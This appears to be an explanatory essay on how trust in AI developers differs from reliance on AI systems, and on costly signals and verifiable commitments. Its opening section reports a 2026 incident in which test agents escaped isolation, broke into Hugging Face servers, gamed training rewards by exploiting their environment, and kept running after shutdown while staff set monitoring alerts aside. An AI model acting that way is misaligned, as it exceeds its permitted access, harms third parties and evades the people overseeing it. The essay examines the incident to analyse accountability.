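# Trusting AI developers and trusting AI systems: how verifiable commitments can replace faith in stated intentions

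## What is the difference between trusting an AI system and trusting its developer?

An AI developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains AI models and decides how to test, release and change them. People who use its products depend on the software to work and on the company to test it properly, describe it truthfully and keep its promises about it. Someone who says "I trust ChatGPT" may mean that its answers are usually right or that OpenAI behaves responsibly, and evidence for one of these claims is only weak evidence for the other. Philosophers distinguished trust from mere reliance decades before ChatGPT existed, and much of their work applies to AI. More recently, researchers, lawmakers and engineers have looked for substitutes for faith in a developer's word, including binding commitments, compulsory disclosures, independent audits and technical proofs.

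### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company whose platform programmers use to share models and data. The models were working as agents, using software tools to carry out long, multi-step tasks without a person approving each step. OpenAI (2026) explained in a statement of 21 July that the test measured how well its models could attack computer systems, so staff had made them less likely to refuse such work and had left off the filters that guard the public products. OpenAI meant the test to stay inside an isolated environment, but the agents got onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test, and broke in to get them. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) cites OpenAI's later technical report, which found that the agents ran their own code on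 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

The incident was a failure of the system in that agents with a narrow goal used means that nobody at OpenAI had asked for. The company first treated the break-in as a security problem, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes it to models using "misaligned" strategies, meaning methods their developers did not intend, when the tasks were hard. Training may have encouraged this. Sabin describes a training run in which agents probed and exploited their surroundings when the proper tools were missing or broken, and sometimes earned a reward for it (a reward is a score that makes the behaviour that earned it more likely). One agent that was supposed to recreate a program broke into the original, copied the answer and received the reward.

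The allegations against OpenAI concern what people at the company knew and decided. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) draws on emails seen by the newspaper. Months before the incident, two employees wrote to top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said no extra security followed, according to the fuller text that Business Standard (2026) reprinted under the same title. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), citing five unnamed people, dates the complaints to before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded that the company takes every security report seriously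 and has channels for raising concerns, but needs to improve faster, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the Times article.

Other parts of OpenAI's conduct are not in dispute because the company disclosed them itself. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Stephanie Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists them by date. On 26 May, an internal team noticed agents reaching the internet against the rules and did not shut anything down. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff advised that the test could continue. After a more serious alert on 5 July, OpenAI made partial repairs and resumed the work on 7 July. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems between 10 and 13 July. OpenAI shut down the research models on 23 July and found a last active copy still running on 29 July. In its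 technical report, quoted by Sabin, the company concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

Stephanie Nguyen and her co-authors object to calling all this "rogue" behaviour. They argue that the word turns a series of management decisions into a story about an uncontrollable machine, which helps the company defend itself. They are right about the decisions, but they go too far when they add that a model's outputs are simply the result of human choices. Nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target, and a tendency to cheat on hard tasks is a property of the model that would still be there for its next user. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and critic of the company whom 杨 also quotes, blamed both poor security and careless training that left the models inclined to behave this way. He did not think other AI companies were much better.

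Either fault could have existed without the other. OpenAI would have stopped the run in May or June if its monitoring had been better, but its models would still have been prone to break out. If the models had behaved better, nothing would have happened at Hugging Face and no customer would have noticed anything, but the two employees' emails would count against the company just as much as they do now.

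### What people depend on the system for, and what they depend on the developer for

A model is a very large set of numbers produced by training, with a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Customers mostly use it as part of a system, in which the developer has added instructions, filters and tools. Developers write and publish two main kinds of safety document about their models. A safety framework is a developer's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework, and promised in July to review the incident under it. A system card reports the tests, risks and safeguards for a particular model, and is published only when that model is released. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was, by OpenAI's description, an internal research prototype that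 it never intended to release.

A bookkeeper who sorts a firm's invoices with an AI system depends on it for correct output and stable behaviour. It should treat next month's invoices the same way as this month's, and do nothing else with the firm's files. She can check much of this herself. If she picks fifty invoices at random, sorts them by hand, and finds that the system got all fifty right, she can be 95% confident that its error rate on invoices of that kind is below about 6%. Checking more invoices would give her a tighter figure.

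She cannot learn from checking invoices whether the developer ran the tests in the system card as described, or left out the ones that went badly. She also depends on the developer to test for long enough before release, to look after models it has not released, and to handle later changes decently, such as putting a different model behind the same product name or quietly dropping a policy. Her good experience with the product is relevant to hardly any of this. Some of it matters even to people who never use the product. Ryan (2020) points out in *In AI We Trust* that people who choose not to hand any task to AI are still vulnerable to it. Hugging Face was in that position in July, when the harm came from another company's laboratory, in part from a model that nobody outside that company could have bought.

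Outsiders depend on the developer even to learn what went wrong. Stephanie Nguyen and colleagues trace nearly everything known about the incident to four sources. Two come from OpenAI, a technical report and a briefing that its researchers gave at a security conference. The third is a timeline published by Hugging Face. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research wrote the fourth, an outside report that by its own account did not cover how effective the safeguards or OpenAI's investigation were.

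### Trust and reliance

A person relies on something when they act on the expectation that it will perform, with no view about its motives or duties. They trust an agent when they rely on it and also think it owes them something, so that it could betray them. The philosopher Annette Baier made this distinction in 1986, taking the possibility of betrayal as the sign of trust. C. Thi Nguyen illustrates it in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* with someone who happens to pass his door at five to noon every day. Nguyen can use the footsteps as a signal to go and teach, and if they don't come one day, he will be late and a little disappointed, but he will have no complaint. He would have one if the same person had promised to knock and then forgotten.

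Trustworthiness, unlike trust, means being competent, honest and dependable in whatever others might rely on one for, whether or not anyone does. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, whom Ryan quotes, observes that people often trust deceivers and often fail to trust those who are honest. So a poll in which people say they trust an AI company measures their attitudes, not the company's trustworthiness.

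Baier argued that betrayal makes sense only if we expected goodwill from the other party. We credit the people we trust with caring about us, and betrayal is the discovery that they don't. O'Neill's counterexample is a patient who trusts a doctor purely for her professionalism and expects no warmth from her. Karen Jones kept goodwill in her 1996 account, which describes trust as optimism about another person's goodwill and competence, together with the expectation that they will be moved directly by the thought that we are counting on them. By 2012 she was emphasizing responsiveness, by which she meant that trustworthy people treat the fact that others count on them as a reason to do what they are counted on to do.

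These accounts are hard to apply when the other party is a corporation. Some people at OpenAI surely care about the users, and the two who wrote the emails seem to have cared a good deal. But they did not make the decision, and there is no obvious way to tell whether the company itself cares about anyone.

The political scientist Russell Hardin described trust without reference to feelings, as "encapsulated interest". I trust you when I believe you have reason to count my interests among your own, usually because you want our dealings to continue or have a reputation to keep up. It isn't enough for our interests to coincide, since you have to take mine into account because they are mine. This account fits companies better than one based on feelings, because a developer that depends on subscriptions has a reason to keep its subscribers content. But that reason doesn't extend to conduct customers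 never find out about, and it competes with other reasons. If the Times's account is correct, the executives were weighing monitoring against a release date, and part of the harm from misjudging it fell on a company to which they weren't selling anything in the transaction.

On Katherine Hawley's 2014 account, which requires neither goodwill nor encapsulation, trusting someone to do something means believing they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. Distrusting them means believing they have the commitment but not relying on them to meet it. Where there is no commitment, neither word applies. This seems right. If a developer never undertook to keep an old model available, a customer whose work depended on it is inconvenienced when it disappears, but not betrayed. For Hawley, commitments can come from promises, but also from roles and circumstances, whether or not one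 wants them. OpenAI, for example, was committed to staying out of Hugging Face's servers without having to promise it.

Whether or not companies have goodwill, they have commitments. They sign contracts, publish policies, are subject to laws and take on duties when they sell products. An outsider who follows Hawley's account of trust can ask which commitments a company has and how well it has kept them, without having to work out its motives. Her account explains what trust is, but not why anyone would expect a company to keep a commitment that has become expensive. It also gives an outsider little help when the commitment is vague or is not a verifiable claim, meaning one that is precise enough, and backed by enough accessible evidence, for someone else to test.

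### Can anyone trust an AI system?

In 2019, a group of experts whom the European Commission had appointed to draw up ethical guidelines for AI said that the public should be able to trust the technology itself, as well as the people and organisations around it. Ryan thinks that including the technology is a mistake about what trust is.

1. If A trusts B to do something, A is confident that B will do it, believes B competent to do it, and is vulnerable if B fails. People can stand in all of these relations to an AI system.
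2. On what Ryan calls the rational account, trust is nothing more than this, a prediction from past performance. But imagine a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can predict his behaviour and plan around it. He can disappoint them, but he cannot betray them, because they never trusted him. So prediction gives us reliance and no more.
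3. Trust therefore also needs the possibility of betrayal, and a motive of the right kind in B: either goodwill towards A or a sense of obligation.
4. Goodwill takes a capacity to care. AI systems feel nothing, and the fact that someone is counting on them does not move them.
5. Obligation takes someone whom it makes sense to blame. For an AI system's conduct, the people to blame are those who develop and use it.
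6. So people can rely on AI and cannot trust it, and calling it trustworthy shifts responsibility away from the people who made it.

A defender of Hardin would say that the rational account misrepresents his view. Encapsulated interest requires a view about why the other party will perform, as well as a prediction that they will. It therefore also rules out the sexist employer, who behaves well because of the law and not because of his employees' interests. This answers the objection to Hardin, but it does little to explain trust in an AI system unless one thinks the model has its own interest in keeping its users.

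The claim that AI systems feel nothing is the weakest part of the argument. Ryan was writing about narrow AI, built for specific tasks, and set more general systems aside as speculative. The models of 2026 are far more general, and there is no agreed test for whether they have feelings. Ryan needs the claim because, on this definition, either motive would be enough for trust, so the argument works only if AI systems have neither. Someone who follows Hawley can make the argument from the point about blame alone, because she bases trust on commitments.

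Andreas Matthias argued that it is unfair to hold makers responsible when their machine learns and acts in ways that nobody controls. Ryan's counterexample is a car manufacturer that denies responsibility for a crash because the car was driving itself. Courts and officials have so far reacted much as Ryan would expect. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. Sabin reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident.

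C. Thi Nguyen argues that people can trust objects as well as rely on them. Climbers say that they trust a rope, and people who have lived through an earthquake say that the ground betrayed them. Philosophers of trust tend to treat this as loose talk for reliance, but Nguyen points out that people rely on the ground just as much after an earthquake as before. The difference is that they can no longer walk about without thinking about it. He concludes that one form of trust is an unquestioning attitude: to trust X to do P is to have an attitude of not questioning that X will do P. This attitude combines a disposition to accept immediately that X will do P with a second disposition to deflect questions about the first. Strong enough evidence can overcome it, but minor doubts do not. People need this kind of trust because their attention is limited, and a climber who keeps thinking about the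 rope climbs badly. When something trusted in this way fails, the shock is like being let down by one's own hands or memory, because one had made it part of how one acts.

On this account people can trust an AI system, and many do, but this may not contradict Ryan. Nguyen says that he doesn't want to criticize ropes morally and that he is describing one kind of trust alongside the familiar kind between agents. Ryan has already considered Mark Coeckelbergh's related idea that people may have a "quasi-trust" in machines that seem to them like social partners. Ryan grants that people can say they trust such machines, but holds that the trust is misplaced. So the disagreement is partly about what to call "trust". Nguyen adds that people who trust in his sense stop checking, as users of AI do, and that this is hard to notice. One of his examples is a memory researcher who lectures on the fallibility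 of human memory yet never doubts her own recollection of breakfast. He counts her as trusting her memory. By the same standard, a person who agrees that chatbots make things up, but pastes each answer into a report unread, trusts the chatbot.

Nguyen also considers an objection from Sanford Goldberg, who holds that when a phone fails and its owner feels betrayed, the feeling is really about the company that made it. Nguyen gives two reasons for thinking that this explanation is incomplete. First, makers no longer fully understand some of their artefacts, and he gives machine learning as an example. Second, a climber who wonders about an old rope is concerned with that particular rope's history of falls and abrasion, not the manufacturer's good intentions.

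Both reasons apply to AI models, up to a point. An honest developer can release a model that fails at a particular job, and OpenAI's staff evidently did not foresee what their agents would do. But a developer that runs a model on its own servers can replace the model or change its instructions, whereas a manufacturer cannot swap a rope that a climber already owns. A user who has tested such a system thoroughly has learned how it behaved during the test. To infer that it will behave the same way next week, she has to assume something about the company.

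Jeff Buechner and Herman Tavani widen trust in another way, arguing that people can trust whole networks of humans, organisations and artificial agents. Their example is an eBay auction, in which a buyer deals with technical staff, financial advisers, developers and software all at once. Ryan argues that buyers rely on the website to work and on the algorithms to show related products, but trust the company, or the people in it, to protect them from swindlers and to deal with the swindlers. Separating the parts of the network this way does seem better. When something goes wrong, the buyer first needs to know whom to hold to account, and trusting the people and the software equally doesn't help with that.

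### Services that look like friends

Users do not always keep the parts separate, and the security technologist Bruce Schneier, in *AI and Trust*, expects AI to make the confusion worse. He distinguishes interpersonal trust from social trust. Interpersonal trust, such as trust in a friend, is confidence in the person more than in any particular action, and is supported by morals and reputation. Social trust is confidence that strangers and organisations will behave predictably, and it comes from laws and security technology. Either a friend or the post office can get a parcel across town, but a worldwide delivery company could not run on favours. In Baier's terms, most of what Schneier calls social trust is reliance backed by a legal system.

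Schneier says people make a category mistake when they treat a company as a friend. They talk about companies as they talk about people and imagine that they have relationships with brands, and the companies profit from this. Many internet services are already what he calls double agents, acting for the user and, less visibly, for their owner. A chatbot may recommend a hotel because the hotel is good or because the hotel paid the developer, and the user cannot tell which from the recommendation. A search engine could do the same, but it is easier for a chatbot because people attribute human qualities to whatever talks to them, and easier for a personal assistant because it has to know a great deal about its user to be useful. Schneier adds that people will often have no alternative to trusting these systems, just as they have to trust the only police force in town.

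A chatbot's friendliness comes from its training and design, and would be the same whether or not the developer had tested the model carefully. A user who comes to like the chatbot has therefore learned nothing about the company, but Schneier fears that users will extend their affection for the machine to the company. Ryan has a related worry about the word "trustworthy", which is that it will shift responsibility from the company to the machine.

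Schneier is less persuasive about the nature of companies. He calls them "precisely as immoral as they can get away with", which cannot be quite right, because companies under the same laws behave differently. The claim also leaves out reputation, which he treats as a matter between individuals even though companies spend heavily on protecting theirs. His practical conclusion does not depend on this claim. He argues that if social trust comes from laws and technology, governments have to set rules on transparency and security, with penalties large enough to matter, and that the rules should bind the people and companies behind the AI. He complains that existing laws, including the European Union's AI Act, try to regulate AI systems and not the humans behind them. This is a little unfair to the Act, which places duties on the companies that provide and deploy the systems.

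### Is a company an agent or a structure?

If Schneier is right, a developer is a sort of machine, and people can't trust it any more than they can trust its software. They can only rely on it, given the right constraints. Some of the philosophers Ryan surveys think an organisation can itself have commitments towards people, or even goodwill, so people can trust it directly. Others think trust in an organisation is a complicated form of trust in its members. Nguyen, citing Hawley, writes that on the standard accounts of trust, people can trust group agents such as corporations and nations.

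Christian List and Philip Pettit drew wide attention to a problem with the view that a group is no more than its members. A group that decides by reasonable rules can adopt positions that most of its members reject. Suppose three managers must decide whether to run a risky test, and company policy permits it only if the test environment is isolated and the monitoring is adequate.

| | Is the environment isolated? | Is the monitoring adequate? | Should the test go ahead? |
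|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | yes | yes | yes |
| Manager B | yes | no | no |
| Manager C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

If the three managers vote on the two factual questions and then apply the policy, the test goes ahead, although two of them think it should not. If they vote directly on the test, it does not go ahead. The managers' opinions are the same in both cases, so the company's decision depends on its procedure. An outsider could not predict that decision just from knowing that the managers are sensible and honest.

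The reports from OpenAI describe an opposite case that supports the same conclusion. At least two employees apparently did what a conscientious person should, but the tests continued. According to Stephanie Nguyen and colleagues, OpenAI has since fired three researchers who raised alarms about its internal processes. Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, an outsider whose confidence in the company depended on particular employees would have to reassess it when they left. The company's contracts and published policies stay in force after employees leave, at least until someone changes them.

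So a company has enough agency to be trusted in Hawley's sense. It can make commitments in its own name and keep or break them, and others can blame, sue and fine it, which they can't do to a model. It probably does not qualify in Baier's sense or in that of the early Jones, and people who expect a developer to be moved by their trust are making the mistake that Schneier describes. Even on Hawley's account, a company differs from a human promiser, because conscience may stop a person from breaking a promise, while in a company the individuals who have a conscience may not be the ones deciding, and the only reliable influence on the decision is what the company stands to lose.

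On this view, a developer that behaves well while regulators and auditors are watching resembles the sexist employer in Ryan's example, since both are dependable for as long as the sanctions last. Ryan uses the example to show what such an arrangement lacks, but the women in that office were still better off with the law than with only their employer's assurances. It would also have mattered a great deal to them whether anyone could find out how he treated them.

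## What turns a stated intention into a commitment that can be checked?

A developer that announces it will test every new model thoroughly before release has only stated an intention. Nothing happens to the company if it changes its mind, and outsiders can't tell whether it has. The announcement becomes a commitment when other people can hold the company to it, and a credible commitment if the company will still have reason to keep it when doing so becomes expensive. Economists and scholars of military strategy developed most of the theory of how to turn intentions into credible commitments, and it applies fairly well to AI companies.

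### Why a sincere promise is weak evidence

Economists call a statement cheap talk when making it does not directly change anyone's payoff. Cheap talk can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, describe a firm that must place a new employee, Sally, in a demanding or an undemanding job without knowing how able she is. If she would be bored in the undemanding job if able, and overwhelmed in the demanding one if not, she has no reason to lie, so the firm can ask her. But suppose the demanding job pays better and nobody can easily monitor her work. Then she wants that job whatever her ability, and the firm learns nothing from asking.

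When an AI developer warns that its model often invents legal citations, customers can generally believe it, because the developer doesn't want them to use the model for court filings and then blame the company. A developer's claim to be careful is weaker evidence, because careless companies also want customers, recruits and governments to think them careful, and so will say the same thing.

Farrell and Rabin also consider a case in between, where Sally wants the firm to think she is slightly more able than she is. The firm then can't rely on a precise claim, because she would exaggerate it a little. It can rely on a rough one, because claiming the next category up might get her a job she can't do. This may innocently explain some of the vagueness in corporate promises, since a listener who can't check a precise claim has no more reason to believe it than a rough one. The two economists concede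 that people tell the truth more often than their incentives would suggest. That is a reason to give some weight to a person's promise, and perhaps rather less to one edited by a legal department.

A sincere promise can also fail. In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described a problem called time inconsistency, work that contributed to their Nobel prize in economics (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2004). A plan is time-inconsistent when it is the best one to announce now but will not be the best one to carry out later. People and companies adjust to what a government announces, and their adjustments change the government's incentives (Knowledge at Wharton). For instance, a government that promises low inflation may find that once unions have accepted modest wage rises, a burst of inflation would temporarily reduce unemployment.

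A developer's incentive to keep a promise to test for as long as necessary can weaken in the same way. Customers sign contracts, researchers take jobs and legislators hold back from regulating, partly because of the promise. By the time the model is ready, the company has received most of these benefits but still faces the cost of delaying release. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), says that developers recover much of the expense of training a frontier model (one at or near the highest level of capability at the time) in the few months before competitors catch up, so every week of delay costs them money.

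Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, discuss how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They describe two difficulties that companies also face. In what they call a power shift, the promiser outgrows the constraints that used to keep it in line and is then tempted to break its promise. For example, a laboratory that promises to delay releases gives up far more once it has a billion users than it did when it had no products. In a type shift, the promiser itself changes, because new people take over or the existing ones come to want other things. An outsider who judged a company's founders correctly would still have to guess who will be in charge when the company has to keep its promise.

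### What a promise and a check are worth

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change someone's opinion. Take an outsider who thinks a company is as likely to be trustworthy as not. (All the figures in this example are illustrative and describe no real company.) Suppose every trustworthy company would make a certain safety promise, and so would 90% of untrustworthy ones. Once the company has made the promise, the probability that it is trustworthy is

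0.5 × 1.00 ÷ (0.5 × 1.00 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.53

so the outsider should move from 50% to about 53%. Now suppose that, instead of the promise, she learns that the company has passed a check that 95% of trustworthy companies pass and only 20% of untrustworthy ones do:

0.5 × 0.95 ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.20) ≈ 0.83

This raises her estimate from 50% to about 83%. She learns so little from the promise because nearly every company makes it, and she would learn just as little if every company that made it were sincere at the time.

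A failed check would be even more informative. Only 5% of trustworthy companies fail, against 80% of untrustworthy ones, so a failure should lower the outsider's confidence that the company is trustworthy to about 6%. But a company can easily make the check less informative by commissioning three independent checks of this kind and publishing only the best result. An untrustworthy company could then publish a pass 49% of the time, so an outsider who reads about the pass should be only 67% confident that the company is trustworthy.

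The example's least realistic assumption is that 100% of trustworthy companies would make the promise. A scrupulous company may refuse to promise something it isn't sure it can deliver. If only 80% of trustworthy companies would make the promise, while 90% of untrustworthy ones still would, hearing it should slightly lower the outsider's confidence in the company, to 47%.

Even a good check only shows what the company was like at the time, and its leaders and temptations may be different a year later. To rely on the promise for longer, an outsider needs some reason to think that whoever runs the company then will find the promise worth keeping.

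### Binding oneself and giving hostages

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that people can make themselves believable by giving up the freedom to act otherwise. His example is a buyer who wants to pay no more than $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. Telling the seller that $16,000 is his limit achieves nothing, because the seller knows that he would go higher. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. If he then agreed to $19,000, he would gain $1,000 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet. The bet makes $16,000 his real limit, and the seller, who can see this, has to accept that price or look for another buyer.

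Schelling noticed that the seller can defeat the arrangement by paying the third party a modest sum to call off the bet. The same could happen to an AI developer that promised its largest investor to delay risky releases, since both might prefer to go ahead when the time comes. The power to waive the promise should therefore belong to someone who has no reason to use it.

Textbooks count the right to be sued among the legal privileges of corporations. Schelling explains that it is a privilege because a company that nobody could sue couldn't make a promise that others could enforce, so it would have trouble borrowing money or signing contracts. Where the law doesn't help, people have to put something else at risk, and Schelling mentions that in an earlier age they exchanged hostages.

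The economist Oliver Williamson applied this idea to ordinary business in *Credible Commitments* (1983), which distinguishes credible threats, which one side makes to get ahead of a rival, from credible commitments, which are reciprocal acts that protect a relationship. Both usually involve investments that are specialized and hard to reverse. A hostage in this sense is anything valuable that the promiser will lose by cheating, such as a cash bond. The bond makes cheating less profitable, and if the money goes to the injured party, it also covers some of the damage. A company's willingness to post a bond is also some evidence that it means to keep its word, because a company that plans to cheat expects to lose the money. But a bond is useless if the holder would never take it, and a sensible company will post one only with a holder it trusts not to take it without cause.

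### When breaking a promise does not pay

For a company that cares only about money, breaking a promise does not pay if

probability of detection × penalty > gain from breaking the promise

Suppose, again for illustration, that a developer has promised four weeks of testing before each release and could earn an extra $40 million by skipping two of them. If the penalty is $100 million and the chance of being caught is 10%, the expected penalty is $10 million, and the company comes out $30 million ahead on average by breaking its word. Raising the chance of detection above 40%, or the penalty above $400 million, would remove this incentive. Smaller increases in both can also work. For example, a 25% chance of losing $200 million is an expected loss of $50 million. If the company also had to hand back its gain when caught, the penalty needed at a 10% chance of detection would fall only slightly,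 from just over $400 million to just over $360 million.

A developer's growing power can weaken its commitment. When the developer first made the promise, skipping two weeks of testing might have been worth only $5 million to it, so an expected penalty of $10 million was enough to deter it. The promise and the penalty haven't changed, but the company has grown so much that they no longer bind it.

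Real cases are messier, in ways that mostly favour the company. A regulator that punishes only half of the breaches it discovers has in effect halved the chance of detection. A company without assets cannot pay a large fine. The person who makes the decision may have a bonus that depends on the release date and pay none of the fine. But the penalty also includes the company's other losses, such as customers and staff who leave in disgust, and these can far exceed the fine. Many people also keep promises even when they would gain by breaking them. The condition is needed because others would not, and outsiders usually can't tell which kind of person they are dealing with.

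### Signals that cost something

A company can try to show that it is trustworthy by sending a costly signal, which is an action that is easier for a trustworthy company to take than for an untrustworthy one. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University applied this idea to AI in its 2023 report *Decoding Intentions*, using four kinds of signal from the political scientist Kai Quek. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) classifies signals by when the sender bears the cost and whether the size of the cost depends on what the sender does later. These two distinctions give four kinds of signal, of which scholars of international relations had previously studied only two, sunk costs and tied hands.

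| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Does the cost depend on what it does later? | AI example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes: it pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Large investments in facilities for testing AI |
| Instalment costs | Later, often repeatedly | No | Continuing verification of AI systems, or accounting for the use of AI chips in data centres |
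| Reducible costs | Now | Yes: it recovers some of the cost by keeping its word | Investment in models whose internal workings people can interpret |

CSET defines a costly signal as one whose sender loses something if it fails to follow through. The definition fits tied-hands signals perfectly but sunk-cost signals badly, since a company that builds a testing laboratory has spent the money whether or not it ever tests anything there.

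A public commitment to test models binds a company because breaking it would damage the company's reputation. Schelling adds that both the promise and the outcome must be public, a condition AI companies often fail to meet. If outsiders cannot see whether the tests took place, the company has not risked its reputation by promising them. The audience must also care whether the promise is kept. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign rival, and a developer's customers might likewise forgive a shortened test that got them a better model sooner.

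A testing laboratory is a sunk cost, and it is evidence of a company's honesty only if a dishonest company would not have found it worth building. In the extreme case that Patell and Guest analyse, sunk costs fail completely as signals, because an aggressive state gains more from seeming peaceful than a peaceful one does and will therefore spend at least as much. Companies rarely have that much at stake. An honest developer can also expect to keep its good reputation for longer, which gives it more reason to invest in one. Still, a laboratory that brings in enough government contracts would be worth building even for a dishonest developer.

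Anthropic held back its first Claude model until another company had released something similar, and CSET's case study of language models treats this decision as an instalment cost. Quek distinguishes instalments that the sender cannot escape from ones that it can stop. A delayed release is the second kind, since the company can end the delay on any day, and this brings back the problem of time inconsistency. Quek's remedy is to combine such costs with tied hands, for instance by promising publicly to continue. Many observers assumed that Anthropic had made such a promise and would not push the frontier of capability forward. But a participant in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, reported asking the company whether it had a policy against releasing models well beyond the state of the art, and being told that it did not and that it thought Claude 3 had been noticeably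 ahead when it came out. The observers had inferred a rule from one act of restraint, and neither side had a text to consult.

Anthropic later made a more expensive decision. *The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland, reports that on 7 April 2026 the company published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at cyberattacks for general release, and offered the model only to selected partners so that defenders could prepare. Giving up general sales of its best model cost Anthropic revenue, but it was also excellent publicity, and a less scrupulous company might have done the same to avoid blame for a wave of break-ins. The decision is therefore decent evidence that Anthropic is cautious, but weaker evidence that it is trustworthy in general.

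Reducible costs are the least familiar of the four. Quek's example is a government that builds bomb shelters to show that it is ready to fight. It pays for them at once and recovers some of the value only if it does fight, because the shelters then save lives. Similarly, a developer that spends money on making its models interpretable can later monitor them better and more cheaply, but it has wasted much of the money if it never meant to monitor them. Patell and Guest think that reducible costs are among the more promising signals. They suggest escrow, in which a neutral party holds the promiser's assets as a hostage, in Williamson's sense, and returns them only if the promiser keeps its promise.

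Quek tested the four kinds in controlled experiments. All four made a signal more believable when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when it was low. These results concern what the audience believed, so they cannot show whether senders who pay reducible costs are more likely to keep their word.

The absence of any of these signals can also mislead, because an honest company may be unable to afford them. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) draws on the argument that careful AI development is a collective action problem, in which even well-meaning companies cannot afford better practices while their competitors avoid the expense. A small developer that sends no costly signal may be careless, or it may lack the money.

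### Claims that someone else can test

Signals are indirect evidence about a company's character. It is often simpler to ask whether a specific claim the company makes is true. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020), a report with 59 authors that grew out of an April 2019 workshop, took this approach. By then, more than 80 organizations had published ethical principles for AI. The principles were not binding, and outsiders could seldom tell whether a company was following its own. The report compares this with aviation, where passengers trust an aircraft maker because of the laws, technologies and institutions that surround it rather than its safety advertisements.

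"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" defines a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement for which people can use evidence and arguments to assess how likely it is to be true. "When we put these 10,000 published requests to the model, it gave usable instructions for making a nerve agent fewer than five times" meets this definition, unlike "Our model is safe", because anyone with access to the model could repeat the test and show the claim to be false. The definition does not require proof, which the paper reserves for the mathematical field of formal verification. Most claims about AI development can only be judged more or less likely to be true.

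Brundage and colleagues sort the ways of supporting such claims into three groups and make ten recommendations. The institutional mechanisms change people's incentives or make their behaviour easier to see:

- Developers, governments and civil society should set up a task force to study how outside auditors could examine AI systems and who would pay them.
- Developers should run red team exercises, in which staff or hired experts attack a system to find its flaws, and share what they learn about doing this well.
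- They should try out bounties, or cash rewards, for outsiders who report bias and safety problems.
- They should share more information about incidents.

The software mechanisms provide evidence about particular systems. Standards bodies should work out what records developers of safety-critical AI must keep so that investigators can trace what went wrong. Developers and funders should support interpretability research, especially where it would help auditors. Developers should also build and use tools that train models without exposing personal data, and measure those tools against common standards.

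Under the hardware proposals, industry and academia would develop security features for AI chips, and at least one laboratory would measure in detail the computing power that a single project uses. Governments would buy more computing power for academics, who otherwise cannot repeat a company's experiments to check its claims.

These requests are modest. Most are for research, pilots or sharing, and the one on auditing is only for a task force. None specifies what should happen to a developer whose claim turns out to be false. The paper acknowledges that some important claims cannot be verified at all, and that governments and standards organizations still have to bring developers' incentives into line with the public interest. It also argues that a developer might want its competitors' claims to be verifiable, because a company that can see that its rivals are testing properly is under less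 pressure to cut corners. This would ease the collective action problem.

Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) kept seven of the mechanisms in a shorter sequel in *Science*, *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, and left out the hardware ones. They added that audits can only contribute to trust if people trust the auditors and failing an audit has real consequences. They also explained that developers share so few incidents because a company that reports its own failures damages its reputation and cannot count on competitors to do the same. They suggested anonymous reports to a trusted third party, or a legal requirement to report. There had been a little progress by then. Twitter had offered bounties in July 2021 to anyone who could find bias in the program that cropped its users' pictures, and a public database had collected more than a hundred AI incidents.

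Avin and colleagues separate trust in people from trust in technology much as Ryan does, but they mostly leave people's motives out of their proposals. This seems sensible, because a company's motives are about the hardest thing to check, and an outsider who can verify what the company does has less need to know why.

### The parts of a checkable commitment

Most verifiable claims describe the past or present, but a commitment is about the future. To check a commitment, an outsider has to know who has promised to do what, by when, what evidence they will provide, who will examine it, and what happens if they fail. A company might pledge to "thoroughly test our most powerful models for dangerous capabilities before we release them". This pledge and the figures in the rewritten version are invented, but some of the pledges that AI companies made at the White House in 2023 are about as general.

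| Part | Vague pledge | Checkable version |
|---|---|---|
| Who | "We" | The company and all its subsidiaries, with the chief executive signing for each model |
| What | "Thoroughly test our most powerful models for dangerous capabilities" | For every model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, specialists spend at least 200 hours trying to get it to break into ten agreed practice networks. If it breaks into any of them, the company does not use or release it without a list of agreed safeguards |
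| By when | "Before we release them" | At least 14 days before anyone outside the test team uses the model, including the company's own staff |
| What evidence | None | Complete logs of all tests, including those that staff abandoned, which the company keeps for five years |
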